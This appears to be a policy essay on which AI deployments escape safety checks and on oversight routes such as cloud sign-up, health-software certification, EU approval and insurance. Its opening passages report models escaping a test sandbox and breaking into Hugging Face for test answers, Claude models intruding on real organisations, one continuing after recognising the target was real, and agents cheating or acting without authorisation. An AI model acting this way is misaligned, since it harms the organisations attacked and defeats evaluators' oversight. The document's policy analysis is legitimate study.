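For a test, OpenAI made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no buyer, app store or customer would have had an occasion to ask about it.

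OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

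Six cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, so a short check would almost certainly have missed the problem. This rate is not a forecast for ordinary use, because the intrusions depended on a faulty setup and four of the six came from the same scenario.

Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour. If so, a check at the point of use would have examined a safer version than the one that caused harm. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British government evaluation, separate from the companies' own tests, also found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

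A cloud company renting chips to an AI developer would learn little of this from the bill. But only a few companies build models this capable, so a regulator can oversee them directly, as under the state laws on large developers. Outside evaluators can also work inside the company. After the incidents, OpenAI arranged an assessment by the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research, and Anthropic began talks with METR about a similar review.

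### Browsers, private buyers and foreign hosts

If a federal hospital tests the note-taking assistant and publishes the result, a private hospital can use that result, but nobody will have tested the assistant with the private hospital's own records and tools.

An AI service that people use in a web browser can avoid all three points if its maker runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells nothing to governments. An app store that removes a "nudify" app cannot stop the maker from offering the same feature on a website.

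A model developed abroad is not necessarily hosted abroad. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. Many of those Chinese models may run on machines in the United States, where an American sign-up duty could apply. The duty might not cover an American model running in a data centre abroad.

Governments have their own reasons to encourage domestic hosts. Hugging Face (2026) notes that a country can run open-weight models on its own hardware and depend less on foreign-controlled clouds. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical work. A firm that moves to a local host may be doing so to obey those rules. Applying safety checks to that firm would require governments to cooperate, such as by accepting each other's test results.

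### Agents that call other agents

Suppose the hospital's assistant sends a prescription request to a pharmacy's agent, which asks an insurer's agent whether the patient's policy covers the drug. All three companies may have passed a check when they opened their accounts, but nobody has tested the three agents together.

If each agent independently loses an important detail in 1% of tasks, a chain of three loses one in about 3% (1 − 0.99³). The true figure could be higher because, in Vaid's experiments, agents cheated much more after seeing another agent's cheating accepted.

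This gap is growing. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI agents at work daily rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. Among the teams with agents in Amplify's survey, the share whose agents could change data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. Many teams require a person to approve what an agent does, but Mozilla reports that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time.

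A declaration at sign-up could list the outside agents a product may call. Testers could then run some common combinations. If agents could find new partners on their own, the list would soon become incomplete, so the firm would also need to record the calls.

### Are the missed systems more dangerous?

Systems that pass through a host can do serious harm. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in attacks on about 30 organisations, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Because the attackers were using a commercial service, Anthropic could watch for misuse, and it eventually uncovered the operation. Detecting the attacks would have been much harder if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

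The number of home users probably overstates the danger, because most run small models, often for harmless tasks. The danger comes from a minority who give a capable model tools and remove its safeguards, and no seller can cut off their access.

Unreleased models inside AI companies are a much smaller group but may be the most dangerous per system. They can be more capable than anything on sale, and companies sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Private buyers, by contrast, use many of the same products as governments, and there is little reason to think their systems are worse than governments' systems.

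The average system that the checks miss may therefore be no more dangerous than the average system they reach, but the missed systems probably include some of the most dangerous ones. A government that reported only the percentage of systems it had checked would hide this.

### Borrowing from the public assistance offices

Congress faced a similar gap with Motor Voter, because many adults had no driver's licence. It therefore added voter registration at public assistance offices, which many of these people already visited.

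For people who run models at home, the nearest equivalent is the download site. Hugging Face could require whoever uploads a popular model to attach an evaluation, without asking anything of the people who download it. A few evaluations would cover much of this use, since SentinelLABS found that the same three families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, ranked highest however it counted them.

Modified models would be harder to cover. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and an evaluation of the original may not apply to any of them. There is also often no company to ask. In one breakdown of Hugging Face downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models from users with no listed affiliation made up 38.7%, a larger share than any country's.

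People without driving licences were not trying to avoid voter registration, but someone who wants an AI model without safeguards can avoid a download check by getting the model from another site or a friend. The check would therefore mainly help people who want a safe model and don't know which to choose.

### Health-record software

Certifying health-record software could reach many private hospitals that federal purchasing misses. The US health department certifies this software through a voluntary programme, and more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

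Under a rule that took effect in February 2024, developers in this programme must also give users a "model card" with detailed information about any prediction tool they supply as part of their certified software. The definition covers technology that learns from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" to support decisions. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis would qualify.

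The duty covers much less than the 96% figure suggests. A hospital can buy a prediction tool from another firm and connect it to its records. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that the record-system developer does not have to describe that tool, even if its results appear inside the certified software. This exception would normally cover the note-taking assistant. A built-in assistant might be exempt too, because it is unclear whether drafting a note counts as a prediction or recommendation.

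The government now wants to remove the model cards. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the proposed rule, HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, including the one on prediction tools. Public comments were due by 27 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *HTI-5*, and the department does not appear to have finalised the change.

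Officials argue that the cards have no demonstrated clinical utility, and they also cite the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The first argument has some merit, since a doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to read a technical description. But the department made its proposal less than two years after the rule took effect, which left little time to find out whether hospitals used the cards to reject or adjust bad tools. The department could have studied that first, or proposed replacing the long description with a few test results.

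### European product approval

European law will attach AI requirements to approvals that some products already need. Makers of medical devices and lifts, for example, must show that their products meet EU safety rules before selling them, and an independent body often has to review the evidence. Under the AI Act, if such a product relies on AI for safety, or is itself an AI system, that review will also cover the AI. Makers will have to show how they manage risks, what data they used, how people can oversee the system and how accurate it is.

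The maker can put all this into one set of technical documents, much as a driver gives her details once on a combined licence and voter registration form. A substantial change to the AI system requires a new assessment. Because the duty is attached to the product, it applies to private sales and to products made outside Europe.

It has produced no results yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in these regulated products and on 2 December 2027 for most other high-risk systems. The delay gives companies and reviewers time to prepare, but until then products can reach hospitals without the new checks.

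Many AI systems will never need this kind of approval. Software that recommends a drug dose probably counts as a medical device, but an assistant that only drafts notes probably does not, even though a missing dose can harm a patient in either case. Makers of medical devices also choose and pay the body that reviews them. Given what happened in Gujarat, it would be wise to have someone else recheck a sample of that body's decisions.

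### Insurance

An insurer could ask for a safety report when a firm buys or renews liability cover. This would reach private sellers and browser services, including those that run models on their own machines. Policies usually renew every year, so insurers would soon reach existing customers too.

Insurers also have a better reason than hired auditors to assess a product accurately, because they pay if it causes a loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has begun to combine insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Other insurers have moved away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and insurers that adopt them have no reason to test for the risks they exclude.

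Even an insurer that accepts the risk may test too little. Suppose a small firm's assistant has a 2% chance each year of causing a claim for $1 million, and a $15,000 test would halve that chance. The test would save the insurer an average of $10,000 a year, so the insurer would probably skip it. But if patients suffer $5 million of harm and the policy pays no more than $1 million, the test would prevent an average of $50,000 of harm a year and be well worth doing.

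Insurance also depends on victims being able to prove who harmed them, which is hard when several firms supplied parts of the product. Home users rarely buy liability cover for their software, and no ordinary policy would cover the worst accidents at an AI company. A legislature could require firms selling high-risk AI to carry insurance, but it would still need to set a minimum test, or insurers might compete by asking fewer questions.

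### Would checks drive firms away?

Critics can argue that attached checks burden honest firms while other firms move to routes without checks. In the invented example of 1,000 systems, a cloud sign-up check produced 302 accurate reports from 600 firms. If a stricter version drove away 100 of those firms, the accuracy of the remaining reports would have to rise from 70% to 84% to keep the total at 302. Even that would not make up for the loss if the firms that left had the most dangerous products.

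Many developers could switch easily, since half of those in SlashData's survey already use both open and closed models. But running a model means maintaining servers and handling sudden demand, which developers named among their main problems with open models. Only 51% of developers using open models had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Few firms would start running their own model to avoid a ten-minute form, though some might to avoid a three-month review.

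Some evidence suggests that compliance is already a burden. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that organisations are moving AI work away from public clouds. Between 50% and 60% of respondents in each region said their organisation had delayed or cancelled at least six AI projects in the past year because of governance, compliance or regulatory issues. Cloudera, a data software company that sells tools for running AI outside public clouds, commissioned the survey of 1,500 technical staff. The survey does not show that firms left the cloud to avoid safety checks, and some of the projects may have been cancelled for good reason.

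Checks can also hinder people trying to prevent harm. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team used open-weight models to investigate. The programmer Simon Willison argues that the incident shows that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. A slow identity check on the best hosted models could leave defenders with weaker tools during an attack, while attackers used any tools they could find.

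A legislature could limit the damage by requiring long tests only for products that can do serious harm, and by having hosts approve security teams before those teams need urgent access. To find out whether firms were leaving anyway, it could count accounts and product listings before and after the check began, and ask the firms that left where they went.
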